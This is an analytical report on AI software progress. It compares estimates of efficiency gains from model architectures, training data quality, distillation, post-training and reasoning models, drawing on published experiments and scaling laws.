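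The figure could understandably halve between versions because it depends on extrapolating two slightly different slopes over a very wide range of compute. The team's fitted exponent for the Transformer is 0.094, and an LSTM exponent of 0.071 would roughly reproduce the latest results. By the formula for unequal slopes, the Transformer's advantage then grows as C^(0.094/0.071 − 1), or C^0.32, which is an increase of about 185-fold between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP. The increase would be about 1,300-fold with an LSTM exponent of 0.065 and about 35-fold with 0.077. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the LSTM exponent, the estimated gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

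Exponents are hard to measure this precisely. Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.154 for their own Transformers, with a different tokeniser and different data. Researchers have also had years to learn how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs, so a better recipe might make the LSTM line steeper. Similarly, SGD seemed to work badly for Transformers until someone found the right settings. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens. If LSTMs lose information from longer texts, as their fixed memory suggests, the Transformer's true advantage could be larger than measured.

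Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the extrapolation heroic. The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the compute of 2023, and the way gains depend on scale might change at larger scales. He also reports that the team had little compute.

Translation results allow a check on the extrapolated figure. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculated the Transformer's gain over earlier translation systems, using data from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-German system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the basic Transformer outperformed it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, 23 times less. In English-to-French translation, a larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and roughly matched a combination of models that had taken 1.2 × 10²¹, 52 times more. The first version of the experimental paper extrapolated to a 91-fold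 gain at the scale of 2017. The translation results support a gain well above the 7.9 measured in tiny models, but they suggest that the extrapolation may be somewhat high. The comparison is loose, because translation differs from predicting web text and combining several models uses compute inefficiently.

### What is left for 2020 to 2025

Developers of leading language models had adopted the Transformer by 2020, so its 352-fold gain over the LSTM does not count as progress after that year. Dividing the experiments' total gain of 3,360-fold by 352 leaves a gain of about 9.5-fold by 2023 over a Transformer scaled by the advice of 2020, or 2.1-fold a year. The commonly cited rate of threefold a year would have produced a 27-fold gain over the same three years.

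The figure of 9.5 excludes post-training and better data. If better data contributed a factor of three, as estimated from other papers, including it would raise the total to about 28. Uncertainty in the LSTM's exponent makes the figure of 3,360 unreliable but hardly affects the 9.5, because the LSTM drops out of that comparison.

Other assumptions affect the estimate more. The starting point uses the components of 2017, but OpenAI had replaced at least one of them by 2020, since GPT-3 used the cosine learning-rate schedule. If all the newer components were standard by 2020, the gain would fall to about 7-fold. But Chinchilla scaling was worth more in larger runs. The first version of the paper put its gain at nearly tenfold for 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the paper's compute figure for 2025. With the factor of 2.6 for everything else, that makes about 25-fold in five years, or 1.9-fold a year, compared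 with 243-fold for five years at threefold a year.

Mixture-of-experts is the most doubtful entry. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it gives at most a twofold gain at any scale, based on several comparisons with ordinary Transformers. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One reports a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at only 10²⁰. Replacing the twofold gain with even the smaller of these would raise the 9.5 to about 33, which is more than the threefold trend requires, without any contribution from data.

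The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM also cannot explain the high rates that Ho's team and MIRI found for 2023–2025, because those estimates compare Transformers with other Transformers. If the compute needed for a given test score really fell 6-fold or 16-fold a year in that period, the cause must be methods that differ between these models, such as mixture-of-experts, better data, distillation or post-training.

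### Why the yearly rate depends on the reference method

Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers in which no new method appears. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary Transformers. The gain against LSTMs comes from the growing compute budget. In the extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as the cube root of compute, and frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year in the data they used. The cube root of 4.2 is 1.61, so the advantage grows by about 61% a year.

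The same effect can bias statistical studies of published models. Later models are usually larger, so efficiency gains that come from scale can look like the result of steady invention. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that rising compute may explain much of what such studies attribute to the passage of time.

Forethought compares efficiency growth with and without rising compute budgets, using the first version's figures. If compute follows its historical path, the gain over LSTMs from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. If every run stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, with a doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so progress after the switch would look much slower still. Forecasters therefore cannot apply a rate measured against an old method to today's models.

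### A second set of experiments

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, sorted improvements by how their benefits change with scale. A compute-independent improvement brings similar gains in small and large training runs. A compute-dependent improvement brings a large gain in large runs but has little effect on performance, or even harms it, in small ones. They first estimated gains from the original papers, and the largest came from improvements they classed as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, but only about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation.

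Many of these estimates are crude. The upper figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also differ in their chips, data and many other methods. The figure for rotary encoding is the size ratio of two models that scored about the same on a set of language tests.

The team then trained small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one method at a time and counted how many training steps the changed model needed to reach the loss that the unchanged model had after 50,000 steps. If the changed model never reached that loss, they compared the two at the lowest loss it did reach. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

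| Method added | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which shares part of the attention calculation to save memory | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
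| FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention on a chip | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their division of methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent. The compute-dependent methods became less harmful in the larger model, but the combined gain from the methods they call compute-independent fell by almost half, from 3.48 to 1.80, when the model doubled in size. If that decline continued, these methods would provide little gain in a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues saw no such decline when they compared modern and 2017-style Transformers, so the two sets of experiments give conflicting evidence on whether gains from ordinary components persist as models grow.

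The decline in the Chicago experiments is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the team stopped training at 50,000 steps, whereas a full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish learning, and a method that speeds up early training may not improve the final result. Second, some of the reported gains are inconsistent with the reported losses. With sparse attention, the larger model reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the unchanged model's 3.542. By the team's definition, its gain should be at least 1, but the team reports 0.96. The results for multi-query attention have the same problem.

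The experiments also provide evidence on how gains combine. In the smaller model, the separate gains of the three compute-independent methods multiply to 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48. In the larger model, they multiply to 1.92, compared with a measured 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues added new components to an old design, whereas Gundlach and colleagues put old components into a modern one. This may explain why only Sanderson's team found gains that multiplied almost perfectly, though the teams also tested different components.

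FlashAttention speeds up training without reducing FLOP, so a count of FLOP misses its benefit. It performs the same calculation with less time spent on memory access, which cut training time in the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. The Transformer has a similar speed advantage over the LSTM because it can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Training an LSTM at frontier scale would have been impractically slow as well as inefficient.

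### If compute growth slows

If savings grow with scale, measured software progress would slow when compute growth slows, even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace. If growth in frontier compute fell from 4.2-fold to 2-fold a year, for example, the cube-root relationship implies that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow 26% a year instead of 61%. That would not affect developers who stopped using LSTMs years ago, but a similar slowdown would matter for any current method whose advantage still grows with scale, which may include mixture-of-experts.

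Slower compute growth could also make new methods harder to find. The Transformer needed only about 8 times less compute than an LSTM in the smallest runs, and a future method might look worse than existing ones until someone tries it in a large, expensive run. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas do the opposite, looking good in small runs and disappointing in large ones.

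Forethought considers what this means for proposals to limit AI development. One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research into algorithms, because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. If much of that fall depends on ever larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer than they assume, and there would be less need to restrict research. Restricting research into algorithms while letting compute grow would be less likely to work, because large runs make good methods easier to notice; at 2026 scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

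Sanderson and colleagues put more weight on gains that need no additional compute. They expect chip limits to slow progress but not stop it, because researchers could keep finding and combining improvements that work at any scale. Forethought adds that past progress may be a poor guide to progress under a fixed budget, since a later increase to 10³² FLOP could reveal methods that are out of reach in runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

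Recent progress also suggests that compute is not the whole explanation. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods that help only in larger training runs cannot explain that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

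## How much of software progress comes from better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that software progress comes mainly from better training data, and that calling it "algorithmic" hides this. Experiments partly support him. In small training runs, improvements to public datasets between 2019 and 2025 produced larger gains than improvements to public training methods. But the gain from data in those runs was only about 1.5-fold a year, well below most estimates of software progress, and it may shrink as runs get larger.

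### Millidge's argument

Millidge's main example is Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). He says the two models have practically the same design and training setup, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba gave Qwen3 more text, including a great deal of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Although nobody tests it, Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008.

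He also points to AI developers' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data made by human experts, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he can tell, most of it came from large AI developers.

Neither point isolates the effect of data quality. Qwen3 was also trained on more text, which counts as compute, and Alibaba could use two more years of post-training methods. The spending shows that companies value data, but not how much compute it saves them. Millidge concedes that he offers little detailed evidence. He proposes training an old and a new model design on both an old and a new dataset, always with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. He expects the datasets to matter more than the designs.

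### From web crawl to training set

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the largest public experiment on training data, started with 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers ran 416 experiments with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the model design and training settings fixed at each size so that only the dataset varied. Their main score is an average across 22 tests, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect result.

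Some of the gain came from extracting text from web pages properly. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted text, which several older datasets use. Switching to a better extraction program raised the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 20.7 to about 24.

Deduplication removes repeated text, so the model memorises less and trains on more varied text. Li and colleagues compared two deduplication methods and found scores within 0.2 points of each other.

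Filtering mattered more. The team tried seven ways of choosing the best pages. Ranking pages by how many others link to them lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1. The best method, a simple program that scores pages by their words and word pairs, raised it to 30.2. The team trained the program on examples so that it gave high scores to pages resembling good answers to questions, then kept the top tenth. In a test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, training the program on question-and-answer examples led to a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 when the examples were a blend of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

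Developers also choose a mixture, the share of the training text that comes from each source. When Li and colleagues took a third of the text from sources such as Wikipedia, books and code, the score rose by 2.2 points for C4, an older web dataset, but fell by 1.2 points for their own filtered set. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that two modern web datasets did best on different tests, and that a 60/40 mix of the two nearly matched the better one on most tests.

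A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of the finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 50.8% on MMLU, while Llama 2 7B scored 45.8% with seven times the compute. A longer training run, with some code and mathematics added to the data, reached 63.7%, close to the 66.2% of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times the compute. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain, because the MMLU score rose slightly when the team removed every overlap it could find.

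These two factors overstate what the data contributed. Meta's models also differ in design and training settings, and Llama 2 still had the higher average across all 53 tests in the study, 34.1 to 31.8. Meta also trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that make the best use of training compute. By the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the difference in tokens per parameter between the two runs accounts for a factor of about 1.6, which leaves a factor of about 4 for the data and all other differences.

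Comparisons with a fixed recipe give smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues credit DCLM-Baseline with a tenfold gain, but put most older web datasets within about threefold of each other in runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study based on more than 500 training runs, allows a more direct estimate. Its filter reduced the compute needed for a given score 4.7-fold compared with no filter and 1.8-fold compared with DCLM-Baseline, which implies that the DCLM filter alone reduced it about 2.6-fold compared with no filter.

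Modern datasets can still differ considerably in how much models learn from them. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) cites 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, which scored 53.4% on MMLU with DCLM and 42.9% with FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages. But when a trained model could look up passages in either dataset while answering, FineWeb-Edu was as useful as DCLM. FineWeb-Edu therefore probably contained the necessary facts, but models learned less from training on it.

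### Old and new methods on old and new data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran essentially the test that Millidge had proposed. They combined seven public training recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to the open model OLMo 2 (2025), with seven public datasets, from OpenWebText (web pages linked on Reddit) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered web collection). The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP. All models used the same tokeniser, and the researchers tuned the learning rate for most recipes.

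Gundlach and colleagues scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Perplexity is the usual way to compare pretrained models, but they explain, in response to a reader who thought they should have used it, that it is a poor basis for comparing datasets because it depends on which text the models have to predict.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a 12-fold gain, and improvements in recipes over the same length of time gave a 3.7-fold gain. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale.

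The split between data and recipes is uncertain. Multiplying their separate gains gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, when they changed both together. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, adding the new recipe after the new data gives only another 1.25-fold, while adding the new data after the new recipe gives another fourfold. Data's log share of the combined gain is therefore 92% if data is added first and 52% if the recipe is. Patel and Han do report that data and recipes affect test scores almost independently, but they ran each combination only once.

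A comparison of costs gives a similar figure for data. *Nanochat*, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on the main DataComp-LM score seven years later at about 1/600 of the cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that better data accounts for a factor of 8 in this reduction, with the rest from cheaper hardware, better algorithms and faster code. The 8 was chosen to match the total reduction, so it adds little to the evidence from the experiment.

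A 12-fold gain over six years is 1.51-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 38% of the commonly cited threefold rate of software progress and 23% of the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from test scores. But Patel and Han tested only public web datasets, not synthetic text or material from paid experts. Their tests also left out coding and hard problem-solving, where developers have concentrated much of their data work.

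According to the forum post, better data raises benchmark scores and usefulness but probably doesn't improve the ability to predict ordinary text. If so, it could explain much of the rapid progress in test scores since 2023, but little of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from loss.

### Filtering in larger runs

Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, and they suspect that data quality matters less in big models. A large model can absorb a lot of bad text and still learn the useful parts, while a small one has little capacity to spare. They also argue that new recipes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible at all, for instance by keeping training stable, a benefit that doesn't appear when recipes are compared at a small, fixed amount of compute.

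The Apple study measured how the best filter changes with scale. In the smallest runs, models did best with only the top 3% of the text. The best share rose to about 10% at 10²² FLOP and a predicted 30% at 10²³. The fitted formula is

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C the training compute in FLOP. F reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the estimate for GPT-4. Above that, this kind of filtering would save no compute. That is a long extrapolation, and the researchers warn that another curve might fit better near 100%.

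Strict filtering also leaves too little text for large training runs. The top tenth of Nemotron-CC, one of the datasets in the Apple study, contains 630 billion tokens, while developers typically train production models on more than 15 trillion. To reach that total, they would have to repeat the filtered text many times or add lower-quality text.

Li and colleagues found that the datasets that did best at 2.8 billion parameters were almost always the best at 6.9 billion too. This suggests that good datasets remain better than bad ones as models grow, but it doesn't suggest that they save the same proportion of compute at every size.

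### Data that matches the tests

The Apple researchers built their filter to find web pages that resemble benchmark questions. They took only the practice questions from ten standard tests, measured how similar 10 million web pages were to each question, and trained a small program to recognise the most similar pages. They removed copies of the real test questions from one of their two web collections.

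Training on the matched text improved the tested skills but weakened others. In runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on this text averaged 66.5% on the ten standard tests, compared with 64.8% for one trained on DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other tests it scored 44.2%, compared with 46.3%. The choice of tests therefore determines whether the change in data appears as a gain or a loss in efficiency.

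Matching the training text to a single test had a much larger effect. Models trained on text chosen to resemble MMLU scored 53.0% on it, while models of the same size, trained with the same compute on text chosen to resemble WinoGrande, scored 27.7%, barely above guessing. Even when the filter targeted all ten tests, the gain over using no filter varied widely. It was 10.4-fold on a test of school science and 1.8-fold on WinoGrande.

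Developers do something similar without a special filter when they try several datasets and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. Li and colleagues chose the examples for their filter this way. But selecting data to raise test scores can also improve general ability if the tests are varied enough. When the Apple researchers matched text to the 39 other tests instead, the model slightly outperformed DCLM-Baseline on the ten tests they had not targeted.

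Developers can also generate synthetic text for skills that the web covers poorly, or have a model rewrite existing pages. Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten text, with the best pages rewritten in five styles. Without further filtering, models trained on it scored 60.8% on MMLU, compared with 54.6% for the web text from DataComp-LM. Rewriting may not explain the whole gap, because the two collections also differ in how thoroughly their makers removed duplicates. Rewriting also makes it harder to rule out leaked test questions, because developers usually check for matching strings of words, and a rewritten question no longer matches.

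Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, but doubts that they explain everything. Some researchers tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, shows how large the apparent savings can be. Its teacher was BERT, which Google had released in 2018. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of its training compute. Counting only the student, the gain is

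1 / 0.03 ≈ 33

That estimate is too high even by its own method, because DistilBERT didn't fully match BERT's performance. DistilBERT should be compared with an ordinary model that performs 97% as well as BERT, which would have needed less compute than BERT.

The saving disappears when the teacher's training is included. If training BERT counts as 1 unit of compute, making DistilBERT took 1.03 units. Distillation saves compute only when one teacher has many students or is useful in its own right. With ten students, the total is 0.13 units per student, a gain of nearly 8-fold. With a hundred, it is 0.04 units, a 25-fold gain.

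The teacher also has to process the training text to produce the outputs the student learns from, which takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, compared with six for training the student. BERT has 1.67 times as many parameters as DistilBERT, so running it adds a little over half the compute used to train DistilBERT. If the 3% excludes this, the 33-fold gain drops to about 21-fold, and that still doesn't count the compute used to train BERT.

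Distillation helps models catch up much more than it advances the frontier, because the teacher model must be trained first. Each better teacher makes better student models possible, so small models can keep improving without a new training method. If the teachers stopped improving, the students would catch up and then stop improving too.

A leading company can still benefit somewhat from training on the outputs of its own models. It can train a large model that it never releases and distil it into the one it sells, which makes the released model look efficient for its recorded compute. It can also let its best model reason at length and train a new model to reach the same answers with less reasoning. The new model can then do more in a short time, but the compute used for the long reasoning should be counted as part of its training compute.

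## Post-training, reasoning models and compute spent on answering

Until late 2024, post-training used very little compute, yet on some tests it raised scores as much as a pretraining run five or twenty times larger would have. Reasoning models then added a further gain of roughly tenfold on science and maths tests. Part of that gain came from using more compute to answer questions, which the formula for effective compute leaves out. Developers also expanded reinforcement learning so quickly that its compute was no longer negligible.

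### What developers added after pretraining

A pretrained model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Early users of GPT-3 got better results by putting a few solved examples before their question. Instruction tuning made this less necessary by training the model on examples of good responses. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI used about 13,000 examples of people carrying out instructions.

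OpenAI then had people compare several answers to the same request and trained a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. It used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to write answers that the second model rated highly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that all this took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining.

Developers also taught models to use tools. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 2023, learned to call programs including a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a translation program. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. It was not significantly better at translation, despite that tool.

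Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs no human judges. The model makes several attempts at a maths or coding problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, which had learned to work through long chains of steps this way. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI’s o1 and DeepSeek’s R1 transformed the industry*, o1 reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest site, while GPT-4o reached the 11th.

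### Gains before reasoning models

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues is the main attempt to express the gains from such techniques in terms of training compute. They relied on published results instead of training models themselves, looking for cases where a small model that used a technique outperformed a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the technique's compute-equivalent gain.

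In one example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and submitted the one rated highest by a verifier, a model trained to judge whether a solution is correct. It outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the smaller model's gain was equivalent to increasing its training compute more than 26-fold.

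When the results allowed no such comparison, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In another maths experiment, human checks of every step in a solution made the verifier better and raised the score by 8 points. A model with 200 times as much pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher, so the gain was

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. The table shows six of them.

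| Technique | Gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 for facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several tests | None | 10× |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | Over 26 in maths | 0.05% | 200× |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | Over 67 in maths, about 5 in science and technology | 10% | Unchanged |
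| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Agent software that searches through possible actions | Over 10 in coding | None | 80× |

These figures are probably too high as measures of general improvement. Researchers who introduce a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. The large models in the comparisons were also sometimes weak for their compute. Google trained its 540-billion-parameter PaLM on too little text for its size, for example, so a small model with step-by-step reasoning could match it more easily. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models.

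The straight-line assumption can also fail badly. It gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test when the scientific text in the table was combined with a vote among many answers, a figure the researchers found implausible. They also expect the combined gain from several techniques to be less than the product of the separate gains, though they had too little data to test this.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes human feedback and reinforcement learning as important changes that are not really quantifiable as efficiency. This is right for tasks that a model without post-training cannot do at any size. But on tests where such models score some points, the gains from post-training can still be compared with those from using a larger model.

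The survey measured single techniques and gives no yearly rate. An informal estimate attributed to Anthropic is that post-training gains are threefold a year, but the company has published no derivation. Multiplying this by the usual threefold rate for pretraining would give ninefold a year, close to Ho's guess of tenfold for all software progress. The match is weak evidence for either figure, because nobody has measured the post-training part. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho explains that there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend.

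### The tenfold gain from reasoning

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (August 2025), applies the same idea to reasoning models. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating test scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that estimate by the compute of the model the reasoning model was probably built on.

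For o1 and GPT-4o, this gave a gain of about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with o3 and other versions of o1, and on two sets of competition maths problems, the hardest level of MATH and a mock AIME. They estimated an overall gain of around tenfold. For Anthropic's models, the estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold, again centred on tenfold, assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

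Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without long reasoning, so its gain over its predecessor can be roughly divided between training and longer reasoning. It was already better than its predecessor with long reasoning off, and turning it on improved the model by about as much again. A tenfold gain would then be roughly 3.2-fold from training multiplied by 3.2-fold from longer reasoning. This doesn't fully separate the two, because even with long reasoning off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Long reasoning increased its output by another factor of 10 to 20.

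The tenfold figure could be wrong in either direction. Later GPT models probably had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve may overstate how much of their improvement came from compute. A curve that rises too steeply reaches o1's score at too little compute, which makes the gain look too small. Epoch AI inferred its published compute figure for GPT-4o from test scores, and an error in that estimate would carry over into the ratio. o3 may have started from a better model than GPT-4o, in which case its gain is overstated.

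Ho and Berg compared reasoning and ordinary models on all the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and better by more than five percentage points on most of the rest. Reasoning hardly helped on GeoBench, where models guess where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and text editing either.

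Checkable answers make training easier, which may explain this pattern. Most benchmarks also have checkable answers, so they overstate the general ability of reasoning models. But easier training doesn't fully explain the pattern, because reasoning models also did better on a test of open-ended, creative answers.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the faster rise of the ECI since 2024 roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures dominated by programming and maths, but none on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

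### GPT-5 as a test case

A developer can improve its best model while using less training compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Training GPT-5 took roughly 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, and about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search. If its effective compute was also higher, A must have more than doubled in those six months.

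GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of using about a hundred times as much compute for each new generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing the pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining.

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but larger pretraining runs were still improving models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how much increasing pretraining compute should help when methods barely change, using the scores of eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and improved on it at least as much as this trend predicts. However, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to get similar improvements.

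Epoch AI illustrates the saving with invented but realistic costs, in which OpenAI spends $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. If reasoning methods replace 90% of the pretraining, the same performance costs $22 million instead of $202 million, about a ninth as much. The 90% comes from the tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated, so the example adds no new evidence for that gain.

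The reason OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 is less certain. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, training problems and computing power for experiments on such a large model, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments.

More efficient training explains only part of the doubling of A, because GPT-5 can reason for longer before it answers and may have learned partly from a larger model.

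### A one-time boost

In 2024, reinforcement learning could improve models with little extra compute because developers had used so little of it. If a model takes 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training, tripling pretraining takes another 200 units, while tripling post-training takes another 2. Epoch AI judged that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, so it gave the same improvement for a hundredth of the additional compute.

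Reasoning post-training can grow much faster than total training compute only while it is a small share of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1 unit and the rest of training stays at 100, it reaches 10 units after four months, 100 after eight and 1,000 after a year. Total training compute rises by only 9% in the first four months, from 101 units to 110, but then reaches 200 after eight months and 1,100 after a year. At the fivefold yearly trend, total compute grows about 1.7-fold every four months, which easily covers the first increase but not the third. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year.

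Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

Each tenfold increase in effective reinforcement learning compute seems to have brought a similar improvement. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares o1-preview, o1 and o3, each of which probably used about ten times as much of this compute as the one before. Each new model improved on the last by about one standard deviation of human performance on Codeforces and the AIME. If that pattern holds, progress from reinforcement learning alone must slow once another tenfold increase requires multiplying the whole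 training budget.

Test scores show no slowdown so far. The ECI was still rising at about 14 points a year in 2026, two years after o1. The argument could still be right, because companies may have kept up the pace by spending more on training in total, or by finding better methods or training problems. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, but this can't be checked because there is no public compute figure for GPT-6 Astra.

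### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for reinforcement learning in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. Most of them used a model with 8 billion parameters, which practised on maths problems. The researchers set aside 1,000 problems and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. The success rate followed an S-curve:

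R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (K/c)^B)

Here c is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial success rate, and R_max is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute increases. K is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best recipe, B was about 2 in one comparison. With that value, a run achieves 50% of the possible gain with compute K, 80% with 2K, and 94% with 4K.

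In their longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. Those 100,000 chip-hours are only about 1/2,500 of the number estimated for Grok 4, although the team used newer chips.

The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. A larger mixture-of-experts model used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and still outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model, and its ceiling was much higher. Allowing longer reasoning during training slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Developers who want to keep gaining from reinforcement learning therefore have reason to enlarge the pretrained model too. This supports Epoch AI's expectation that total training compute would start growing quickly again.

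The compute-equivalent gain is hard to define when two training recipes have different performance ceilings. In one comparison, using more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. On the fitted curves, no amount of compute would bring the old recipe to 61%, so the gain from this small change is infinite at that level. But removing the change from Khatri and colleagues' finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, because other parts of the recipe prevented the same errors.

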